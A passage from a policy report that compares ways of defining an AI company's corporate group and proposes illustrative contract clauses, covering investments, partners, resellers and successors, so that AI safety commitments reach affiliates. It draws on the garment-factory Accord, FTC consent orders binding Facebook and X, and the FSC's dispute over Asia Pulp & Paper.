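Read literally, the definition's main sentence excludes sister companies such as Alder Labs and Alder Robotics because neither controls the other, even though factors such as family control and hidden ownership clearly point to common owners. Greenpeace's *Shining Light on the Shadows*, a method that campaign groups developed for applying the definition, fixes this by adding companies "controlled by the same individual/s". For an AI group, the factor about land would also need to refer to data centres or model weights.

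Under Greenpeace's method, an investigator first maps the companies that a group acknowledges, then looks for others that may be linked to it. The investigator gathers evidence for and against a link under each factor and rates it as strong, partial or absent. The investigator then combines the ratings, invites the companies to respond, and rechecks the findings about once a year.

One piece of strong evidence is enough for a strong overall finding if no other evidence contradicts it. Greenpeace recommends that customers and lenders then hold the whole group responsible for any violations. If the evidence is only partial, Greenpeace advises caution and further research, because the case for punishment is unproven.

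The ratings allow for innocent explanations. One shared director is not evidence of control, because minority investors often appoint a director. A shared address doesn't count either if it belongs to a firm that provides registration services to many unrelated companies. But some of the standards are severe. If close relatives run two businesses, they must prove that the businesses are independent, and a letter of denial isn't enough. A brother and sister who work separately might find that hard to prove.

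Greenpeace defines control broadly enough to include "the ability to exert effective influence over a company", and more than one business can control the same company. Alder Inc. and Poplar would therefore both be responsible for Aspen. It is less clear whether Alder Inc. controls Larch. Greenpeace counts an investment as strong evidence of control if it is large enough that the investor could reasonably make demands about how the company is run. Alder Inc. might meet that standard with its 49% of Larch's shares, but Larch could argue that Alder Inc. gave up its votes so that it couldn't make such demands.

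Users of the method can also set a "critical stake", a percentage below 50% at which they treat an owner as having control. Greenpeace lists thresholds that other bodies use for other purposes. International accounting rules presume significant influence at 20%, anti-money-laundering standards set the threshold for disclosing owners at 25% or less, and British takeover rules define control as 30% of the votes. A critical stake of 25% of the shares would bring Larch into the group, but Greenpeace recommends that users announce the figure before they apply it to any company.

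### One group under every test

In the table, Alder Inc. is the signatory, and for the sanctions, export and Anthropic rules it is treated as the restricted owner. The percentages are the share of each company's emissions that Alder would report.

| Test | Alder Labs | Aspen | Maple | Larch | Willow | Elm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US sanctions and export rules | In | In | In | Out | Out | Out |
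| Anthropic's rule for customers | In | In | Probably in | Probably out | Out | Out |
| Power to direct (affiliates) | In | In | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Equity share | 100% | 60% | 36% | 49% or 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Financial control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Operational control | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Accountability Framework | In | In | In | Open to dispute | Out | Out |

The equity share approach gives two possible figures for Larch because the Greenhouse Gas Protocol counts a stake only if the investor has some influence over the company. If Alder Inc. has significant influence despite its lack of votes, it counts 49% of Larch's emissions. Otherwise Larch is an ordinary financial investment, like Willow, and Alder counts none of its emissions.

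The tests give the same result for Alder Labs, Willow and Elm, but different results for the joint ventures and the large minority stake. Even the broadest test excludes the fund's 8% holding and the reseller, so Alder would need contracts to extend its commitment to them.

### Precision against reach

A 50% threshold is easy to check when the share register is public, but a parent can sell down below it and still control the subsidiary. Suppose Alder Inc. cuts its stake in Aspen from 60% to 49% by selling shares to Poplar, but keeps the right to appoint most of Aspen's directors. Under the sanctions test, Aspen leaves the group, and so does Maple, because Alder's only link to Maple runs through Aspen. Both stay under the affiliate test. Alder's equity share falls only from 60% to 49% for Aspen and from 36% to about 29% for Maple.

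Meta bought 49% of Scale AI. A buyer may stop short of half because of competition law, accounting or the seller's wishes, so a stake just below the threshold does not prove evasion. Still, a promise that covered only majority-owned companies would not have applied to Scale.

Even a precise threshold can't be applied if nobody knows who the owners are. The palm oil certifiers left one company outside First Resources' group partly because secrecy laws hid its ownership. Under the American export rule, the exporter would have to resolve such doubts before going ahead. An AI commitment could follow the export rule by treating a linked company as part of the group until the signatory shows otherwise. That would remove the advantage of hiding an owner, but a company with an innocent reason for confidentiality would have to disclose more.

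A list of factors is harder to get around than a fixed threshold, which a company can avoid by adjusting one percentage. But applying the list takes more work, and Greenpeace acknowledges that its own method is labour-intensive. The work would be more manageable in AI than in palm oil, because only a few companies develop the most powerful models. The greater difficulty is that the result depends on who applies the factors. Campaigners might use the eight factors to find a large group, while a signatory applying them to itself could weigh them differently and find a small one. A fixed threshold leaves both less room for judgement.

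A scope clause could combine the two approaches. Alder Inc. might make its commitment "for itself, for every company connected to it by an unbroken chain of holdings of at least 50%, and for every other company that it has the power to direct". This would cover Alder Labs, Aspen and Maple. Aspen and Maple would remain covered after the sale to Poplar, because Alder would still appoint most of Aspen's directors. Larch would not be covered unless Alder gained some power over its decisions.

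The threshold would settle the easy cases without an investigation, and the control test would make it less useful to reduce a stake to 49%. Alder Inc. could also publish a list of the companies it counts as part of its group, so that outsiders could challenge an omission. Each signatory of the September 2026 accord has agreed to hire an auditor, who could compare the list with ownership records and shareholder agreements. The definition should still determine which companies are covered, because a list alone would miss any company Alder created after publishing it. BIS had this problem with its Entity List.

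## Terms for investments, partners, resellers and buyers

Alder Inc. can't give orders to Willow, in which its fund holds 8%, or to Elm, which resells Alder Labs' models. But it can withhold money or models until they accept its terms. It can also insist on a flow-down clause, which requires them to impose the same terms on the companies they deal with.

The model clauses below are illustrations written for this report and don't come from any company's policy. In each, "we" means Alder Inc. and every company it controls. Publishing a clause would bind only Alder's side, so Willow and Elm would also have to sign contracts containing the terms.

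### How clothing brands reached factories they didn't own

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The factories inside had made clothes for foreign brands, which did not own the factories. Many brands then signed a legally binding safety agreement with trade unions. Its current successor, the International Accord (2023), works in four steps.

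1. Each brand gives the Accord's staff a list of its suppliers in the countries covered.
2. A safety officer who is independent of the brands, unions and factories has the buildings inspected and publishes the reports.
3. The brand requires the factory to make repairs by a deadline.
4. If the factory refuses, the brand warns it and eventually stops buying from it.

A brand must make sure that any agents it buys through support these efforts, even if they never signed the agreement. A committee decides disputes. It has equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the UN's International Labour Organization. After the committee decides, either side can ask for binding arbitration in The Hague, and courts in the brand's home country can enforce the result. The union federation IndustriALL, however, says arbitration needs the company's agreement. Unions brought cases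 against two brands under the original agreement, and both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

An International Accord (2025) brochure lists more than 1,670 factories and 2.5 million workers in the Bangladesh programme, and another 530 factories in Pakistan. The agreement expires on 31 December 2026 but renews automatically for three years unless a party gave notice by early October.

Repairs started slowly. NYU Stern's *Three years after Rana Plaza* found that only 2 of 1,667 factories had completed their repair plans, though this count excluded partial repairs. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories* later reported that most of the hazards were gone and that the agreement had prevented hundreds of deaths, probably thousands. The consortium supports the agreement, and the number of deaths prevented can only be estimated.

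Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, credits the improvement to the Accord's design, including the power it gives workers' representatives and companies' duty to stop buying from unsafe factories. But Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a rival inspection programme without union signatories, according to NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza*. After three years, that programme had completed 24 repair plans, more than the Accord had. Devex reported wide agreement that workers in factories under either scheme were safer than before. Inspections and pressure from buyers clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show how much the binding terms added.

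### Investments

> **Illustrative clause.** Before we pay for shares in a company that develops or sells AI, the company must agree to follow this commitment for as long as we hold them. It must tell us every six months about any work that the commitment restricts, and let an independent auditor inspect that work. If it breaks the commitment and does not fix the breach within 90 days, we will sell our shares within a year and publish the reason. We will ask companies whose shares we already hold to accept the same terms, and name those that refuse.

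The agreement remains in force for as long as the investor holds its shares. The final sentence covers stakes like the one in Cogniac that Gradient, Google's fund, bought before Google published its principles.

Microsoft had something close to this clause in AnyVision's pledge, which M12 called the "Portfolio Company Pledge on Facial Recognition", but Microsoft ordered an audit only after allegations in the press. Reports every six months would give an investor a reason to ask questions earlier, and a start-up that lied in a report would breach its contract.

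The duty to sell is the weakest part of the clause. In the earlier example, selling the stake in Birch would end the relationship but leave Alder Labs with a $45 million profit from work it had promised to avoid. A stricter clause would make Alder give away any gain made after the breach. Neither version would take the targeting software away from Birch, so the terms Birch accepts before it gets the money matter more than the duty to sell.

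### Partners

> **Illustrative clause.** We will give another company a copy of a model's weights only if it agrees that neither of us will let the public use the model, even in a small trial, until our Joint Safety Board approves in writing. Each company will appoint the same number of members, and they will choose an independent chair. The board will send its written reasons to the directors of both companies within a week.

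The words "even in a small trial" would have covered Microsoft's 2022 test of GPT-4 in India. The record would let directors check what executives tell them about approvals, which was reportedly a problem at OpenAI.

The independent chair is taken from the garment agreement and would prevent tied votes. The chair would also help when the partners compete, since one of them might otherwise cite safety to delay the other's product. A developer with several licensees would need the same term in every licence, or the least cautious licensee could release the model first.

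The clause still works only if the partner brings its plans to the board. Alder Labs would need a remedy it could use without going to court, such as a right to withhold its next model.

### Resellers

> **Illustrative clause.** A company may resell our models only if its customers, and any further resellers, agree to follow both our usage policy and the reseller's own. If the policies differ, the stricter rule applies. The reseller will report suspected serious breaches to us within five working days. Either of us may suspend a customer's access to the model while we investigate.

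If OpenAI and Microsoft had used this clause in 2023, Microsoft's cloud customers would have had to follow OpenAI's ban on military use as well as Microsoft's own rules. OpenAI would have had to decide whether the ban covered a Pentagon research unit that wanted to experiment with its models.

"Stricter" is easy to apply when one policy forbids something that the other allows. It is harder to apply when one policy requires human review for a use and the other limits that use to licensed professionals. A customer could meet both conditions to be safe.

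The reseller would report only suspected breaches, so the developer would not receive every customer's prompts. A hospital could keep its records private from Alder Labs unless Elm had reason to suspect misuse. But Elm has to monitor its customers to detect breaches, so if it has switched off monitoring for a government customer, it will have nothing to report.

### Buyers and successors

> **Illustrative clause.** We will not sell or license a covered model's weights, or consent to another company hiring the team responsible for them, unless that company and its ultimate parent first publicly adopt this commitment. The same rule applies to mergers and to the sale of any company we control. The contract will name an independent body that can enforce the commitment after the deal.

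This clause would have applied to Microsoft's deal with Inflection, in which the start-up allowed Microsoft to hire its team. It could not have stopped OpenAI's staff from following Altman to Microsoft in 2023, because employees can leave without their employer's consent. The independent body is included because the seller may no longer have the staff, money or interest to enforce the terms.

The FTC has long bound successors in its orders. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) required Facebook to pay $5 billion and accept new privacy rules. Those rules bind Facebook and "its successors and assigns", whether they act directly or through any subsidiary or affiliate they control. The Department of Justice said the parties drafted the 20-year terms to cover companies such as WhatsApp and Instagram.

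That wording extends to companies below Facebook but doesn't mention a future parent. If Cedar bought all the shares of a company under such an order, the order would still bind that company, but Cedar could argue that, as a mere shareholder, it wasn't bound itself. The model clause therefore requires the buyer's ultimate parent to adopt the commitment too.

Twitter's privacy order stayed in force after the company changed owners. Fortune (2023) reported that Twitter paid $150 million in May 2022 for breaking a 2011 privacy order and accepted a stricter version. Elon Musk bought the company about five months later and turned it into X Corp. In 2023 X asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to end or change the terms. The court's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023) described X as Twitter's "successor in interest". According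 to Insurance Journal (2023), the judge held that the court "lacks the power" to release X from the FTC's own order.

X then petitioned the FTC on 15 May 2026, arguing that the agency had imposed the terms on "a company that no longer exists" (MediaPost, *Musk To FTC*, 2026). *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders* (Swift, 2026) reports that X wants the terms to end by the end of 2026 and that other technology companies will probably seek the same relief. Otherwise, X's obligations run until 2042, according to the privacy group EPIC. Budington (2026), in *EFF and Allies*, opposed the petition on behalf of a digital rights group.

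A letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026) replied that X "is Twitter's successor" and that Musk knew what he was buying. MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reports that twelve states nevertheless backed the petition. The petition was still open in late July.

The order seems to have affected conduct under the new owner. The campaign group Check My Ads quotes a 2024 FTC finding that Musk had directed employees to take actions that would have violated the order, and that long-serving security staff intervened. A voluntary pledge would have given those staff weaker grounds for intervening, because breaking it would not have exposed the company to a fine.

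Even so, an order doesn't guarantee compliance. Twitter violated an order it had been under for years, and Facebook paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated a 2012 order, without admitting or denying them. Companies also dispute who has authority over an order. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports Meta's argument that only a court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the Facebook settlement. An AI commitment should therefore name the body that decides disputes, as the garment agreement does.

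### Letting outsiders check

> **Illustrative clause.** We will publish a list of every company that this commitment covers and update it within 30 days of a change. We will also publish every exclusion, including investments, resellers and customers on different terms, in as much detail as the law allows. We will not make any arrangement in order to avoid this commitment. If an arrangement made for another reason has that effect, we will correct or disclose it within 60 days of finding out. Each year an independent auditor will inspect the records of every covered company and publish its conclusions.

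A ban on deliberate avoidance would rarely be enforceable by itself, because intent is hard to prove. The clause therefore also covers arrangements with an innocent purpose, but allows the company to disclose the gap instead of closing it.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood and paper, has tried to police whole corporate groups. Its *Policy for Association* lets it cut ties with an entire group if any part of the group engages in practices the policy forbids. The group then loses the right to use FSC's labels and can return only after working through a plan to remedy the harm.

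The FSC's *Standard Operating Procedure to Determine Corporate Group Control* (2025) explains how the FSC decides which businesses belong to a company's group. The company first submits a map of its group with supporting documents. The FSC compares the map with company registers and other sources. If credible evidence links another business to the group, the FSC can presume that the business belongs to it unless the company proves otherwise. Finally, the company signs a statement that everything it supplied is true and complete.

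When FSC cut ties with the Indonesian company Asia Pulp & Paper (APP) in 2007 over destructive forestry, customers including Staples and Walmart stopped buying from it. This cost APP an estimated $300 million in one year, according to Eco-Business' *Forest Stewardship Council lifts suspension of Asia Pulp & Paper harms remedy process*.

It was harder to determine which companies belonged to APP's group. Campaigners believed that it included Paper Excellence, a Canadian company that held FSC certificates. In June 2024, FSC's *Investigation Report finds no corporate control* (2024) announced that a law firm had examined company records and found no such link between the two companies. Jackson Wijaya was the sole owner of Paper Excellence, while his father owned APP. FSC could not publish the records because they were confidential and it had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

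Five months later the son filed notice that he was taking over APP, after what ICIJ described as years of denying connections. The earlier finding may have been correct when the lawyers made it, since an owner can buy a second company at any time. But family control is one of the factors in FSC's definition, and outsiders could not see why it had not counted. Paper Excellence, by then renamed Domtar, responded that it and APP had separate management and would remain distinct (Nip Impressions, *Domtar issues statement*).

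FSC suspended APP's remedy process in January 2025 and commissioned a new legal review. Campaigners objected that the first law firm also worked for Domtar. FSC then had to look for another firm, Global Paper Money reported. In July FSC restarted the process before the review had finished, arguing that more delay would hurt the communities waiting for redress. Thirteen campaign groups replied that nobody could assess the harm until FSC had settled which companies were responsible for it.

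An auditor of AI companies could avoid some of these problems. It should not work for the companies it investigates, and it should publish its reasoning on disputed affiliates even if the documents stay private. FSC's *Corporate groups* (2026) acknowledges that FSC is "not an investigation firm" and relies mainly on public information and what companies provide. An auditor with a contractual right to inspect every covered company would have much better evidence.

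### Objections to wider terms

**Cost.** Brands pay between $250 and $100,000 a year to run the International Accord, depending on their size, plus separate fees for each country's programme. Repairs cost more. Brands promised to make them financially feasible for factories, but none of the factory managers interviewed for LSE reported receiving loans or other help. Start-ups could face a similar problem if a large investor demanded audits and left them to pay. A $100,000 annual audit would consume 2% of Alder's $5 million investment in Birch every year. Alder could pay for audits itself, limit them to companies in sensitive fields, and accept signed declarations from the rest.

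**Weak leverage.** A brand can move its orders to another factory, but an AI developer may depend on its reseller. A developer with a strong product still has some bargaining power, because cloud companies want the best models. Anthropic relies heavily on Google and Amazon for computing power, yet its June 2026 rule on keeping customers' records applies on both companies' clouds.

Governments are harder to persuade, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. If a government refuses a developer's terms, the developer can accept the government's terms or lose the sale, and no clause can change that. The clause on exclusions would at least require the developer to disclose that it had accepted different terms.

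**Antitrust law.** Competitors that agree on terms of business can break the law, especially if they agree not to deal with particular companies. Even the suspicion of a violation can scare companies out of an agreement. In 2023 more than half the members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, a UN-backed climate group, left after American state attorneys general questioned whether the group was legal.

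Each developer can reduce the risk by adopting its own clauses without consulting rivals. An independent body could publish model terms for anyone to use, as long as developers remain free to set their own prices and choose their own customers. Companies that want a joint agreement can ask the authorities for guidance first. One person they can ask is Andrew Ferguson, whom the senators' July letter addressed as FTC chairman. Stan reported that he is also a vice chair of the AI task force that met the accord's signatories in December, but his presence gave the companies no immunity.

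**Classified work.** A developer may be unable to learn how an intelligence agency uses its model, and it can't publish what it does learn. The garment agreement offers a partial solution for confidential customers by publishing a single list of all factories in the programme but keeping secret which brand uses which factory. An AI developer could similarly publish how many government customers have exceptions to its usage policies and which rules the exceptions relax. Auditors with security clearance could check the contracts, but neither measure would show whether the agencies obeyed them.

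A wider commitment can cover more conduct even if fewer developers sign it. Suppose ten developers of equal size would sign a narrow commitment covering half of the conduct that worries people, but only seven would sign a wider one covering 90%. The narrow commitment would cover the equivalent of all such conduct at five developers (10 × 50%), and the wider one the equivalent of 6.3 (7 × 90%). The wider commitment would cover more as long as at least six developers signed it.

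The calculation favors the wider version too much if the three that refuse are the ones most likely to cause harm. Bangladesh gives some idea of how large this problem can be. More than 200 brands accepted binding terms while others chose the rival scheme, and NYU Stern (2017) estimated that the two together covered about 63% of workers in export factories, leaving the rest covered by neither.

The International Accord also makes joining easier by separating its general rules from its country programmes. A brand has to join only one programme. An AI commitment could likewise have a core that every signatory accepts and separate annexes on investments, partners, resellers and buyers. Each company would sign at least one annex and publicly list the ones it declined.

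### What the 2026 accord could adopt

The six companies in the White House accord are putting in place the staff and rules these terms would need, but the accord doesn't require any of the additions in the right-hand column.

| What the companies agreed to do | Deadline | What they could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form an internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | Make it keep the public list of covered companies and exclusions |
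| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Give the auditor access to every company in the group, and to contracts with licensees and resellers |
| Announce a roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Set dates for adding the partner and reseller clauses as contracts come up for renewal |
| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | Require approval and a permanent record before model weights move to another company, including an affiliate |
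| Aim to hold a board committee meeting | 31 January 2027 | Have the committee approve exclusions and read the joint board's records |

The rule on moving weights fits most easily into the minimum standards, because they cover technical controls and each company can enforce the rule on its own computers. Auditor access is more urgent, because it will be easier to write into the first contract than to negotiate later. A duty to sell shares or accept arbitration would take longer, because start-ups, partners or unions of some kind would have to agree to it.

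The accord does not cover Microsoft or Amazon as resellers. An auditor hired by OpenAI or Anthropic could read the developer's contract with a reseller, but would need the reseller's permission to check what it had agreed with its own customers.
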